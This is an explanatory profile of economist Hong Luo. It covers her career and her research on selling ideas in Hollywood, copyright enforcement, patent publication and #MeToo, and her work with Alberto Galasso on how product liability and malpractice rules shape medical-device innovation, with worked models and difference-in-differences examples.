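# Hong Luo: economist of innovation, markets for ideas and liability

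## Training, academic posts and the basic terms of her field

Hong Luo is an economist who studies how people sell ideas and how the law changes what firms invent. She works at the University of Toronto, where she is an associate professor of strategic management and economics. She first studied the market for Hollywood film scripts. She later studied medical devices and the lawsuits over them, and since 2019 she has also written on legal liability for artificial intelligence (AI). Her co-author on liability is Alberto Galasso, an economist at the same university.

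In her work on film scripts, medical implants and AI systems, Luo studies how people decide whether to spend money developing an idea. A screenwriter's decision depends partly on the risk that a studio will take the idea without paying, while a device maker's depends partly on what a lawsuit would cost if the device hurt someone. A company that builds AI systems also faces possible liability, but with less certainty, because legislators and courts are still working out who should pay when such a system does harm.

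Luo's interest in law and policy goes back to her student years. As a doctoral candidate, she wrote on her web page that she wanted to understand the role of intermediaries and public policy in markets for ideas, meaning trade in undeveloped or partly developed ideas. She later turned to AI, where the policy question had become pressing. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a short brief for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Galasso and Luo (2024) pointed out that the European Union was revising its product liability rules with AI and robotics in mind. Many businesses opposed the revision, arguing that it would hurt innovation, but Galasso and Luo thought the evidence for that objection was surprisingly thin.

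### Education and posts

Luo earned her first two degrees in Beijing, a bachelor's in finance from Renmin University in 2002 and a master's in economics in 2005 from Peking University, which she and most of her profiles call Beijing University. In her March 2011 curriculum vitae, Luo (2011) also listed short business jobs from those years, including a summer at Deutsche Bank in Hong Kong and part-time work for the Boston Consulting Group in Beijing.

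She then moved to New York University's Stern School of Business, where she finished a doctorate in strategy and economics in 2011. Luís Cabral, an economist of industry and competition, chaired her dissertation committee. The other members were the game theorist Adam Brandenburger, Robert Seamans, who taught strategy, and the economist John Asker, whom she had helped with a study of how a bidding cartel organised itself. For several years she was a teaching assistant in William Greene's doctoral courses on applied econometrics and panel data. Most of her later work on liability relies on panel data, which follow the same firms, places or fields over several periods.

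Luo's dissertation was about when a screenwriter should sell an idea, and its main paper appeared in the journal *Management Science* as *When to Sell Your Idea* (2014). The Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship, supported the work with a dissertation fellowship in 2010.

In 2011 Luo joined the Strategy unit of Harvard Business School as an assistant professor. She later became the James Dinan and Elizabeth Miller Associate Professor of Business Administration there, according to *Hong Luo*, a profile by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She taught the required strategy course for MBA students and her own elective, Good Strategies in Flawed Markets, which approached strategy through market imperfections, such as a buyer knowing less about the goods than the seller does.

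Luo now works at the University of Toronto, though she trained elsewhere. The university's business school, the Rotman School of Management, appointed her associate professor with tenure from 1 September 2024, according to the University of Toronto's *Appointments and Status Changes Report* (2024). The Cato brief, published on 19 June 2024, before the appointment began, lists her at Harvard. Several online profiles still do too and are out of date, including the ITIF profile, which lists a May 2023 roundtable among her recent events, and *Hong Luo*, on the website of the journal *Health Management, Policy and Innovation* (HMPI).

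At Toronto, she belongs to both the Rotman School and the Department of Economics, and she is Academic Director of the Centre for Entrepreneurship in the Faculty of Arts and Science. In that role, she has held 45-minute Friday meetings with students, alumni and staff who want to try out an idea for a company, according to the University of Toronto Centre for Entrepreneurship's *Startup Brainstorming Sessions*. She is also an economist in the AI stream of the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for science-based start-ups that began at the Rotman School. She is an associate editor of *Management Science*, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Hong Luo*, and her Harvard-era profiles also list her on the editorial board of the *Strategic Management Journal*.

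### The joint work with Galasso

Galasso was at Toronto before he and Luo published together. He had held a cross-appointment at the Rotman School of Management from the university's Mississauga campus since 2012, and he joined the school full time in 2018, according to its announcement. Their paper *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016) dates from June of that year, when Luo was at Harvard, and appeared in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2017. According to Galasso's list of publications, *Working Papers*, they followed it with a chapter on AI and a Harvard teaching case on CT scanners in 2019, an article on radiation devices and a Brookings Institution report on emerging technologies in 2021, an article on medical implants in 2022, and an article on laboratory safety, written with Brooklynn Zhu, in 2023. A March 2024 working paper on lawsuits against device makers became *Product Liability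 Litigation and Innovation* (2026) in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*.

### Tort, product liability and malpractice

A tort is a wrongful act that causes harm and for which the injured person can sue for money, called damages. Tort law is civil law, so a defendant who loses pays compensation instead of going to prison. Economists usually say it has two functions, compensating victims and giving people who create risks a reason to take care. Both concern products and practices that already exist. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) argued that economists should also count what they call dynamic effects, the influence of today's liability rules on the technologies that firms develop years later.

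Product liability is a producer's or supplier's legal duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes. American courts distinguish defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A hip implant has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory cracked, a design defect if it follows its blueprint exactly but wears out too fast in every patient, and a warning defect if it is sound but reaches surgeons without a warning about patients in whom it tends to fail. The duty can extend beyond the manufacturer, and an injured patient may also sue the company that sold the raw material. This possibility is important in Luo's study of implants and her writing on AI.

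Malpractice liability is a physician's legal duty to pay for harm caused by professional negligence. The patient must show that the treatment fell below the standard of the profession and that this caused the injury. The doctor is the defendant, and the maker of the equipment may have no part in the case. Malpractice law can still affect what equipment makers invent, because doctors and hospitals are their customers. A surgeon who worries about lawsuits may pay more for a device that prevents mistakes and may avoid a new one that is difficult to use. In the American debate, tort reform means laws that limit liability, for instance by capping the damages a jury can award for pain and suffering.

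Liability risk is the loss that a firm or user expects from being sued. It includes legal fees, lost time and harm to reputation as well as any damages, so a company that expects to win every case still has some liability risk. Insurance removes only part of this risk, since it may cover legal fees and compensation for the victim but cannot restore the time managers spend preparing for trial.

A chilling effect is a fall in innovation caused by fear of liability. It is not always a loss to society, even though business groups use the phrase to criticize the law, because some of the products that firms give up would have hurt people. Galasso and Luo point out in the Cato brief that liability cannot deter firms from making defective products unless it costs the defendants something. To judge whether a chilling effect does more harm than good, one has to know which products disappeared, and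 that is much harder to find out than the number that disappeared.

### Patents and regulatory filings as measures

Economists cannot observe innovation directly, so they measure it indirectly, most often by counting patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, normally until twenty years after the application, in return for publishing how it works. Patents are useful for research because each one has a date, an owner and a technical class, and the records go back decades. A researcher can, for example, count patents for surgical instruments in the years before and after a change in the law.

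Patent counts also have faults. Firms keep some inventions secret, and a change in the law may alter how readily they patent without altering how much they invent. One product may use dozens of patents, and many patents never lead to a product. Patents also vary enormously in value, so a 10% fall in the total could mean losing several breakthroughs or nothing anyone would have used. Researchers try to separate important patents from trivial ones, often by counting how many later patents cite them. For this reason, Galasso and Luo looked separately at technologies of different quality in their study of tort reform.

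Regulatory filings occur closer to a product's sale. In the United States, most medical devices that carry a serious risk need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before firms can sell them, and the riskiest go through premarket approval, the strictest form of review. An application suggests that a firm has a finished device and intends to sell it. But filings exist only in regulated industries, and they omit projects that firms dropped early. A modest change to an old device can also lead to a new filing, and a firm with a finished product may hold back its application for commercial reasons.

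Patents usually come early in a project and filings late, so the two counts can diverge. A company in the middle of a lawsuit might postpone a launch but keep its laboratories running. Its patent count would not change, and someone who looked only at filings might conclude that research had stopped. Galasso and Luo counted both in their work on lawsuits against device makers, and the two did diverge. Neither count measures whether new devices are safer than old ones, so they also used reports of injuries and malfunctions and searched the text of patents for inventions that address a safety problem.

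### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a legislature changes the liability rules for one field of technology, and patents in that field fall from 100 a year to 90. Over the same period, patents in a comparison field that the law did not touch rise from 100 to 120. The drop in the first field may not measure the law's effect, because the number might have changed anyway if, say, research budgets grew or the patent office worked faster. Difference-in-differences therefore compares the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group.

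| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected field | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Comparison field | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Affected field, had it grown like the comparison field | 100 | 120 | +20% |

By this reasoning, the affected field would also have reached 120 patents without the law. It reached 90, which is 30 patents, or 25 percent, below the expected level. The simple before-and-after comparison showed a fall of only 10 percent, less than half of the estimated effect.

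Real studies use many fields and many years, and estimate the effect with a regression. A common form is

log(patents in field i, year t) = a_i + b_t + β × (affected field, after the change) + error.

The term a_i accounts for permanent differences in patenting between fields, and b_t accounts for whatever happened to all fields in a given year. The bracket equals one for an affected field after the change and zero otherwise, so β measures the extra movement in the affected fields. With the numbers in the table, β is the logarithm of 0.75, or about −0.29, which corresponds to the same 25 percent shortfall.

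All of this depends on the assumption that the two fields would have moved in parallel if the law had stayed the same. Researchers can't check this directly, so they look at earlier years. If the two fields were already diverging before the law changed, the comparison is poor. Even if they were moving in parallel, a second shock, such as a cut in public research money, could have hit only the affected field when the law changed.

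Spillovers can also distort the estimate. Suppose ten of the comparison field's 120 patents came from inventors who left the affected field because of the new law. Without them, the comparison field would have grown to 110, the expected level for the affected field would also be 110, and the true shortfall would be about 18 percent. The method would have exaggerated the effect because the law affected the comparison group too.

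Why the law changed also matters. If a state limits malpractice damages because its doctors are already in trouble, whatever caused the trouble may also explain any later change in invention. Economists therefore look for legal changes that arose for reasons unrelated to the research plans of the firms they study, and call these quasi-exogenous. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2022) used a sudden rise in the liability risk of companies that supplied polymers for medical implants.

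## Research on the sale of ideas and on creative industries

In a market for ideas, a biotechnology start-up might license an early compound to a drug company, or a screenwriter might offer a story to a film studio. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the main difficulty of this trade. Buyers cannot tell what an idea is worth without hearing it, but once they have heard it, they may use it without paying.

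Most economists who followed Arrow asked how a seller could still get paid. In her doctoral research, Luo asked how far a seller should develop an idea before offering it, and whether the buyer would agree to listen. Earlier research had largely left the second question aside.

### The screenwriter's choice

Hollywood writers can sell an original idea in two ways. They can pitch the storyline to a studio, which pays them to write the script if it buys the idea. Or they can write the script unpaid and then try to sell it.

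A pitch takes only a week or two to prepare, so a writer does not spend months on a story that interests nobody. The studio also bears part of the cost of writing. But a storyline is easier to steal than a finished script. Copyright does not protect an idea described in a meeting, and it protects a two-page outline much less than a script with its plot, characters and dialogue. Writers and a talent agency's lawyer told Luo that the risk of theft was an important reason to finish a script before selling it.

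Meetings also take up studio executives' time, and a writer whose story the studio has heard and turned down may later accuse it of theft. For this reason, production companies routinely return unsolicited scripts unopened.

Luo put these considerations into a model in which the value of an idea is

V = w + θ + ε_i + ε_s.

Here w is what the studio expects from the writer's track record, and θ is the writer's private knowledge of how good this story is. The writer and the studio learn ε_i, the quality of the story, when they discuss it, and ε_s, the quality of the script, only when a script exists. The writer decides whether to write, pitch or drop the idea. The studio sees the writer's record and the form of the offer and decides whether to meet. If it does, the two bargain over the surplus, which is the expected value minus any writing cost still to come.

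The risk of theft affects the bargain. Suppose that a studio that took the idea could still earn a fraction δ of the surplus, and that the writer could recover a fraction λ of those earnings through the law. If talks fail, the writer gets λδ of the surplus. A deal saves the remaining 1 − δ, of which the writer gets a fraction α that depends on bargaining power. The writer's share is therefore

α(1 − δ) + λδ.

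The writer gets a larger share of the surplus from a finished script than from a pitch because λ is higher for a script. If α and δ are both one half, and λ is zero for a pitch and 0.3 for a script, the writer gets 25 percent of the surplus from a pitch and 40 percent from a script.

The next example compares a new writer and an established writer with the same story, using the same shares as before. It assumes that the story has an even chance of succeeding with the studio, that a script costs $50,000 of the writer's time and that a meeting costs the studio $10,000. If the story succeeds, the finished script is worth $400,000 from the new writer and $500,000 from the established one. The last column adds a case in which the established writer has a better story.

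| | New writer | Established writer, same story | Established writer, better story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of script if the story succeeds | $400,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Writer's expected gain from a pitch, if heard | $43,750 | $56,250 | $93,750 |
| Writer's expected gain from a finished script | $30,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Outcome | Studio refuses pitch; writer finishes script | Writer pitches | Writer finishes script |

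The new writer would prefer to pitch, but the studio does not know how good her story is. If it expects an average surplus of $10,000 from the storylines of unknown writers, its 75 percent share is $7,500, less than the meeting costs. She has to write the script or give up. Here the script is worth writing, but if she thought the story had only a one-in-four chance, she would expect to lose $10,000 on it and would drop it. The studio is willing to read her finished script because writers go to that expense only for stories they believe in.

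The established writer can get a meeting with or without a script. She pitches the ordinary story to avoid writing a script that the studio may not want. But she writes the script for the better story before selling it, because a larger share of a valuable script is worth more to her than the work she would save by pitching.

### The evidence from 1,638 sales

The model predicts that finished scripts will be common among sales by unknown writers, less common among those by writers with a modest record, and common again among those by the most successful. To test this, Luo used Done Deal Pro, a database that tracks Hollywood script deals. In the April 2011 version of her paper, she analysed 1,638 original ideas sold between 1998 and 2003, 55 percent of them as finished scripts. She measured a writer's record by how many of the writer's films major studios had released in the previous five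 years. In 79 percent of the sales, the writer had no such films.

For writers with no such credits, the estimated probability that a sale was a finished script was 59 percent. It fell to 42 percent with one credit and 37 percent with two, then rose to 63 percent with three and 74 percent with four or more. The estimates control for genre, studio, year and whether one of the five biggest agencies represented the writer. Both the fall and the rise were statistically significant.

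The data fit the model less well for unknown writers. In the model, a writer whose record is too weak can never sell a pitch, yet about two in five sales by writers without credits were pitches. Luo attributes this to studios knowing things about writers that the database omits, such as a film still in production. In a short summary on her student web page, she also suggested that a reputable agency helps little-known writers mainly by reducing the studio's uncertainty about them.

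The model also predicts that established writers keep their better stories for finished scripts. Luo tested this by comparing the films' performance. For writers with two credits, she reports that films that began as finished scripts earned 63 percent more at the US box office than those that began as pitches. That figure approximates a difference in logarithms, and the exact conversion is about 88 percent. The finished scripts also reached cinemas about 13.5 months sooner, even after she allowed for their four-month head start.

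This second result is based on 149 films. Two pitches by writers with three credits had become films, and none by writers with four or more, so the estimates for the most successful writers are extrapolations. Luo also considered whether studios spoil the stories they buy as pitches, but this would explain her results only if the damage grew with the writer's record, which she thought implausible. The data also did not support the explanation that writers pitch the stories that would take the most work to write. If they did, pitched films should do better whatever the writer's record, because studios would have screened them an extra time.

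The database included only ideas that sold, so Luo could not observe how many stories writers dropped or how good those stories were, which pitches studios refused to hear, or which finished scripts never sold. The low share of pitches among new writers' sales is consistent with studios refusing to hear them, but the share would also be low if new writers seldom tried to pitch. Luo would have preferred a random sample of ideas offered for sale, including rejected ones, but such data are hard to find. In the abstract of the published article, she wrote that unproven sellers must develop their ideas fully or abandon them. The claim about abandonment comes from the model, because the database did not include abandoned ideas.

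Luo warned that stronger legal protection for ideas might shrink the market for them and hurt inexperienced sellers, because it gives the writer a larger share of the surplus and the studio less reason to take a meeting. In *Grosso v. Miramax* (2004), a federal appeals court in California let a writer sue over an idea under contract law, even though copyright did not protect it. In the 2011 version of the paper, Luo argued that such rulings would harm writers whose records were just good enough to get a pitch heard. She suggested clear and enforceable release forms, in which a writer gives up some claims in return for a chance to pitch.

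### Copyright infringers and patent applicants

Luo has studied copyright in existing pictures with the economist Julie Holland Mortimer. Stock-photography agencies license images to businesses on behalf of photographers, but many businesses use the images without a licence. In *Copyright Infringement in the Market for Digital Images*, Luo and Mortimer (2016) reported that infringement is often uninformed, as users may not know that they are infringing or what a licence costs.

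*Copyright Enforcement* (Luo and Mortimer, 2017) reports two field experiments by a large agency that was seeking payment from firms that had infringed copyright. When the agency substantially reduced the amount it requested, the settlement rate rose only slightly. The same reduction had a large effect when the agency also told firms that it had lowered the price and acknowledged that the infringement might have been unintentional.

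*Infringing Use as a Path to Legal Consumption* (Luo and Mortimer, 2019) reports a later experiment that offered infringers a cheaper product. Luo and Mortimer worked with an agency that sent 24,090 emails in late 2017 to small businesses it had caught using its most expensive images. A three-month licence for such an image typically cost $545 to $1,140. All the emails linked to that licence, and those sent to randomly chosen groups also linked to the agency's cheaper site, where images started at $12. Among the 7,407 cases in which the business opened the email within two weeks, 2.63 percent of those told about the cheaper site bought a licence, compared with 0.17 percent of the others. Luo and Mortimer call this a fourteen-fold increase.

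The multiple is large mainly because almost nobody bought the expensive licence, an "extremely low baseline" that Luo and Mortimer (2023) stressed in the published version. More than 97 percent of the firms that learned of the cheaper site still bought nothing within two weeks, and those that bought spent about $20 on average. Some buyers may also have paid because the email felt like a threat, though the agency had tried to avoid that. Recommending four similar cheap images raised the licensing rate from 2.0 to 2.9 percent, which suggests that the trouble of finding a replacement also put firms off.

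With Deepak Hegde of New York University, Luo returned to the timing of sales in work on patents. Before the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent. The act required publication 18 months after filing. In *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, Hegde and Luo (2018) studied licensing deals in the biomedical industry before and after the change. They compared US patents with no foreign equivalent to a group of foreign patents and US patents with foreign equivalents, which patent offices abroad already published at 18 months.

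After the act, inventors were more likely to license before the patent grant and shortly after publication, and licensing delays fell by about 10 months on average. In Hegde and Luo's online appendix, the comparison group shows no significant rise in licensing around publication, so a general speeding-up of biomedical deals is a less likely explanation. The act also let inventors claim royalties from the publication date, which might have encouraged earlier deals by itself. In Hegde and Luo's model, however, this right adds the same amount to the inventor's payoff whether the deal comes at filing, publication or grant, so it does not change the best time to license, whereas publication can.

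In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu later found that the same act also affected research. US patents received more and faster citations from later inventions than their European twins did, and firms that had faced longer waits for patents increased their research spending.

### The Black List and #MeToo

Studios can also learn about a script from one another. In December 2005 Franklin Leonard, a junior executive at a production company, was frustrated that he could not find good scripts, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Outsiders' Insider*. He started the Black List, an annual ranking of unproduced scripts based on anonymous nominations from film executives. Luo, Macher and Wahlen (2021), in *Judgment Aggregation in Creative Production*, asked how well such a ranking works. Nominating a script takes little effort, so many executives respond, but they apply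 no common standard. A script may also collect few votes because few executives came across it, and outsiders cannot see who read which script. Luo and colleagues found the pooled votes useful despite these weaknesses.

Who gets to write a film also depends on which writers producers choose. In October 2017 journalists exposed decades of sexual harassment by the producer Harvey Weinstein, and the #MeToo movement followed. Luo said on the Rotman School's podcast, *Rotman Executive Summary*, that her first question was whether the movement had created more work for women, especially women writers. *Scandal, Social Movement, and Change* (Luo and Zhang, 2022) compares producers who had worked with Weinstein to those who had not, before and after the scandal. The study covers more than 4,000 film projects started between 2014 and 2019, according to Boston University (2021), where Laurina Zhang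 teaches.

After #MeToo, Weinstein's former collaborators became about 35 percent more likely than other producers to work with women writers, relative to before. Zhang and Luo reported in a 2020 draft that the effect was larger for producers with closer ties to him and that women producers accounted for most of it. New and experienced women writers both benefited. #MeToo also influenced the comparison group, so the 35 percent does not measure its total effect on Hollywood. If other producers also hired more women because of it, the total effect was larger.

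In *Gender Inequality and the Direction of Ideas* (2021), Luo and Zhang studied the content of the stories. They matched Weinstein's former collaborators with other producers on experience and other traits, which left 1,977 projects. Women writers' projects had a female protagonist 68.4 percent of the time, against 27.3 percent for men's. In the December 2022 version of the study, the share of films about women did not change among the former collaborators relative to other producers, despite the increase in women writers. Teams with women on them had become more likely to make films about men, which men had dominated. The female leads in the former collaborators' projects also became less traditionally feminine.

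Most of these papers can be read as studies of how a law or an institution changes which ideas people develop. This reading fits the image experiments least well, since the photographs already existed. Luo has described her interests in similar terms. Her biography for NEXT Canada, a programme for entrepreneurs, includes the question of how firm and public policies influence "the type and quality of new ideas". Her more recent biography at the Creative Destruction Lab describes her as studying how two kinds of legal regime, intellectual property and tort liability, affect innovation.

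## How liability changes what firms invent

In *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990), the strategy scholar Michael Porter wrote that product liability in the United States was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation", and he called for a systematic overhaul of the law. Several legal scholars agreed, and the argument later influenced court decisions and bills in Congress, though little data supported it. Galasso and Luo write in *Punishing Robots* (2019), their chapter on AI, that in 1991 Huber and Litan brought together experts on five industries, who relied mostly on surveys and case histories and were far from a consensus.

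The first large statistical study gave Porter little support. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared what large US manufacturers paid for product liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research and development. At low and moderate insurance costs, firms that paid more for insurance also did more research, mainly on products rather than production processes. The relationship turned negative only where insurance costs were very high. Viscusi and Moore concluded that firms were redesigning their products to make them safer. But they had found a correlation across firms, and a company that launches many new products might spend more on both research and insurance for that reason alone.

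### A model of liability and research

In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo set out a short model in which liability encourages some research and discourages other research. A firm sells a product based on an old technology, O, and can try to develop a new one, N. Its profit from technology i is

b_i − r_i·H.

Here b_i is the profit before liability costs, r_i is the probability that the product injures someone, and H is the firm's expected cost if an injury happens. H depends on how likely the injured person is to sue and on what a suit would cost. It is above zero even for a fully insured firm, because insurance removes only part of the liability risk.

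The firm chooses a research effort x, which is also the probability that the research succeeds. Effort costs x²/2, so each increase costs more than the one before. If the research succeeds, the firm earns the profit from N, and if it fails, the firm keeps selling O. The firm therefore maximises

x(b_N − r_N·H) + (1 − x)(b_O − r_O·H) − x²/2.

A little more effort costs x and brings in the difference between the two profits. The best effort is the one at which these are equal:

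x* = b_N − b_O + (r_O − r_N)·H.

The firm does no research if the right-hand side is zero or less. Under liability, a higher H raises research effort when the new technology is safer than the old one (r_O > r_N) and lowers it when the new technology is riskier (r_O < r_N).

Suppose the old technology has b_O = 0.5 and r_O = 0.2, and H doubles from 0.5 to 1.

| New technology | b_N | r_N | Effort when H = 0.5 | Effort when H = 1 |
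|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Safer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Riskier, far more profitable | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The firm gives up the first technology and works harder on the second. If two firms each had one of these technologies, their combined effort would be 0.3 both before and after the change, and an economist who measured only total research would find no effect. The third technology is as risky as the first, but the firm keeps developing it because the expected profit is so large. Liability is most likely to stop projects that offer only a modest improvement on the old product.

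The model uses the same H for both technologies, although courts may treat new ones more harshly. In an experiment published in 1999, Viscusi found that judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If an injury from a new product costs the firm more than twice as much as one from the old product, liability can discourage the new product even when it is half as likely to cause an injury.

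### When doctors carry the liability

In the malpractice study, Galasso and Luo applied the model to a case in which the user of a technology is liable rather than its maker. Many American states have capped noneconomic damages, the money juries award for pain and suffering rather than for medical bills and lost wages. A cap lowers H for doctors, which affects inventors by changing what doctors want to buy.

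This demand can move in either direction. A doctor who has less to fear from a lawsuit may be more willing to try a risky new treatment that could help patients a great deal, but also has less reason to buy a device whose main benefit is avoiding claims, such as a monitor or a thin steerable wire for procedures in narrow arteries. The second effect should be stronger in fields where existing practice is dangerous, because doctors there buy many devices to protect themselves.

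Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced or removed caps, some of them more than once. Galasso and Luo found that states produced about 14 percent fewer medical instrument patents when a cap was in force (*Punishing Robots* gives 15 percent). For a state with the median 28 patents a year, that is about four fewer. The fall was large in surgery and orthopaedics, where about one doctor in five faces a malpractice claim each year. In dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3 percent do, the estimated effect was small and statistically insignificant.

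Galasso and Luo also sorted the patents into five groups by how often later patents cited them. Patenting did not fall significantly in the least cited or most cited group, and it fell most in the second-most-cited group. In their model, doctors reject the poorest devices whatever the law is, so a cap does not affect demand for those devices. Among the best devices, a cap reduces demand for safer ones and increases demand for riskier ones, and the two changes roughly cancel out. Doctors buy the devices in between mainly to reduce their own risk, so a cap reduces demand for them. Citations are only a rough measure of a device's benefit to patients, so this explanation is less certain than the pattern.

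The study's main weakness is that states chose when to pass caps, perhaps for reasons connected with medicine. But most of the caps applied to all kinds of torts, and the result was similar when Galasso and Luo left out the states whose caps covered only malpractice. Patents for nonmedical measuring instruments did not change with the caps. After Texas and Ohio removed their caps, medical patenting rose by about 48 patents a year in Texas and about 63 in Ohio, relative to weighted combinations of states that had never had a cap.

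The fall was concentrated among inventors who lived in the states with caps, which is also odd because device makers can sell across the country. Galasso and Luo attribute this partly to doctors who invent. From 1990 to 1996, 19 percent of device patents had a licensed physician among their inventors, and the estimated effect on those patents was twice as large as on the others. If this is right, the 14 percent fall mostly measures how local inventors responded, and the national device industry may have responded less.

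### Fear of accidents without a change in the law

Buyers can also become more worried about safety even when liability rules stay the same. In October 2009, a medical centre in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans of the brain. The hospital had used the wrong scanner settings. News coverage of this and other overdoses frightened patients and hospitals, although no product recalls followed.

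Galasso and Luo reported in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2019, published in *Management Science* in 2021) that patents for controlling radiation, shielding people from it or detecting faulty equipment then more than doubled relative to other patents for the same kinds of machine. Some of the new features were simple, such as alerts for high doses. Others required manufacturers to return to a long-abandoned method of constructing images, which was slower and gave poorer pictures but needed much less radiation. Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans after 2010, yet hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. A general fall in demand for scanning would not explain both changes.

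The comparison could exaggerate the increase if manufacturers moved engineers to radiation safety from work on other features of the same machines. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated it with other groups of patents that the accidents were less likely to have affected, and still found an increase. In the study's *Online Appendices*, Galasso and Luo (2020) showed that the FDA also reacted, and began to take much longer to approve radiation devices than comparison devices. Manufacturers may therefore have done some of the new safety research to satisfy the FDA as well as worried buyers.

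After a fatal fire at the University of California, Los Angeles, in December 2008, the university system introduced more inspections, training and rules for dangerous chemicals. This allowed a similar test on academic scientists, who often complain that safety rules waste research time. In *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023) followed 592 of the system's chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017. Laboratories that did experiments published about 3 percent less afterwards, relative to those that did only theory and computing. The difference was not statistically significant, though the result does not rule out a small loss of output. Theorists are an imperfect comparison for experimenters, but the two groups' publications had followed similar trends before the fire. Laboratories that had used the most dangerous chemicals cut back on flammable and unfamiliar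 ones.

### What happens during a lawsuit

The malpractice study and Viscusi and Moore's work are about the threat of liability. Galasso and Luo's 2026 study in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* is about firms that had been sued. The figures below come from its 2024 working-paper version.

A lawsuit gives a firm some reasons to bring out a new product quickly. Customers who hear about the injuries will pay less for the old one, and each further sale may add another plaintiff. In a model in the appendix, Galasso and Luo weigh these reasons against the cost of developing a safer version. A lawsuit makes the firm more likely to introduce that version if

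n(Δ + ρL) > R,

where n is the number of customers, Δ is the fall in what each will pay for the old product, ρ is the chance that a customer joins the lawsuit, L is the cost to the firm if one does, and R is the cost of developing the safer version. With 100,000 customers, a fall of $50 in what each will pay, and a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 claim from each, the left-hand side is $15 million. The lawsuit would make the safer version more likely if it cost less than that to develop, and less likely if it cost more. Whether the firm actually introduces it also depends on things the lawsuit does not change, such as production costs and how useful each product is to customers.

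Firms also have reasons to wait. Lawsuits take up money and managers' attention, and a firm may not know what safety standard it will have to meet until the case is over. A redesign can also hurt the defence, because the plaintiffs' lawyers may present it as evidence that the original product was defective.

To find out which effect was stronger, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. They measured new products by applications to the FDA, and examined 37 mass litigations containing 215,483 cases against 16 of the firms. In these litigations, federal courts transfer similar cases from around the country to one judge, who manages them before trial. Nearly all the cases are dismissed or settled at that stage.

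In years without a lawsuit, a firm had a 37 percent chance of filing at least one application in a product category where it faced litigation at some point. During a lawsuit, the chance was about 15 percentage points lower, a fall of about 40 percent. The estimated fall in the number of applications was similar, at about 45 percent. Litigation typically lasted about seven years. In the first year after it ended, the chance of filing was still about 12 points below normal, and from the third year the difference was close to zero.

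Other firms that sold devices in the same category also filed less, by about 6 percentage points. But in closely related categories, such as other hip implants, neither the defendants nor their competitors significantly changed how often they filed. The defendants filed more often in more distant categories within the same medical specialty, which suggests that they moved people and money there. Patenting rose somewhat in the technical fields affected by the suits, though Galasso and Luo warn that matching FDA categories with patent classes is imprecise.

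Applications dropped soon after a lawsuit began and stayed low until it ended, whether it was short or long. Many firms seem to have been waiting for the litigation to finish, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo the same. If firms had only needed time to develop something safer, they should have started filing again before the longest cases ended. Firms that did not lose in court also filed less.

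### Hidden injury reports and *Riegel v. Medtronic*

The main weakness of this comparison is that lawsuits are not random. A popular device may attract both more research and more lawsuits, which would hide part of the slowdown. Newspaper stories about injuries may lead to lawsuits and also make hospitals wary of new devices, which would exaggerate the slowdown. Detailed sales data were not available for most of the period, so Galasso and Luo compared product categories within the same firm, year and area of technology. When they used the narrowest technology areas, the estimated fall shrank to about 10 percentage points and was significant only at the 10 percent level.

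They then looked for changes in lawsuits that had nothing to do with firms' plans for new products. One came from an FDA programme. The agency normally puts reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database, where plaintiffs' lawyers search for potential cases. From 1999, manufacturers of certain devices could instead send quarterly summaries, which the FDA did not publish. The programme had received 5.8 million reports by the time it closed in 2019, shortly after the news service Kaiser Health News revealed it.

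Only the public reports predicted lawsuits, so of two devices with the same total number of reports, the one with more hidden reports was less likely to face litigation. Galasso and Luo used this difference as an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of a lawsuit and should affect new products only through that chance. Because firms could choose whether to use the programme, Galasso and Luo also tried an instrument based on whether a firm had been active in the 12 product categories whose manufacturers the FDA first told about it. Estimates using both instruments confirmed that lawsuits reduce new products.

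The second source of variation was the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The Court applied federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. It held that devices which had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, were exempt from state liability claims about the features the agency had reviewed, usually the design. The exemption did not cover most devices, which go through a lighter process where the manufacturer shows only that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

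After 2008, litigation over the exempt devices fell relative to litigation over high-risk devices that had gone through the lighter process. Before the decision, a lawsuit over an exempt type of device reduced the chance of a new application by about 12 percentage points. Afterwards the effect disappeared, perhaps because the remaining suits were about faulty manufacturing, which has less to do with the design of new products. When Galasso and Luo used the decision as an instrumental variable, they again found that lawsuits reduced new products.

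The instruments are less useful for measuring the size of the effect. Taken literally, the three estimates mean that a lawsuit lowers the chance of an application by 109 to 353 percentage points, which is impossible. Galasso and Luo think such large estimates suggest that the simple comparison may understate the slowdown. In any case, the 40 percent figure depends on that comparison.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) provides independent evidence that firms responded to *Riegel*. It found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after the decision, relative to low-risk ones, as the model predicts for riskier technologies when H falls.

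### Whether the new devices were safer

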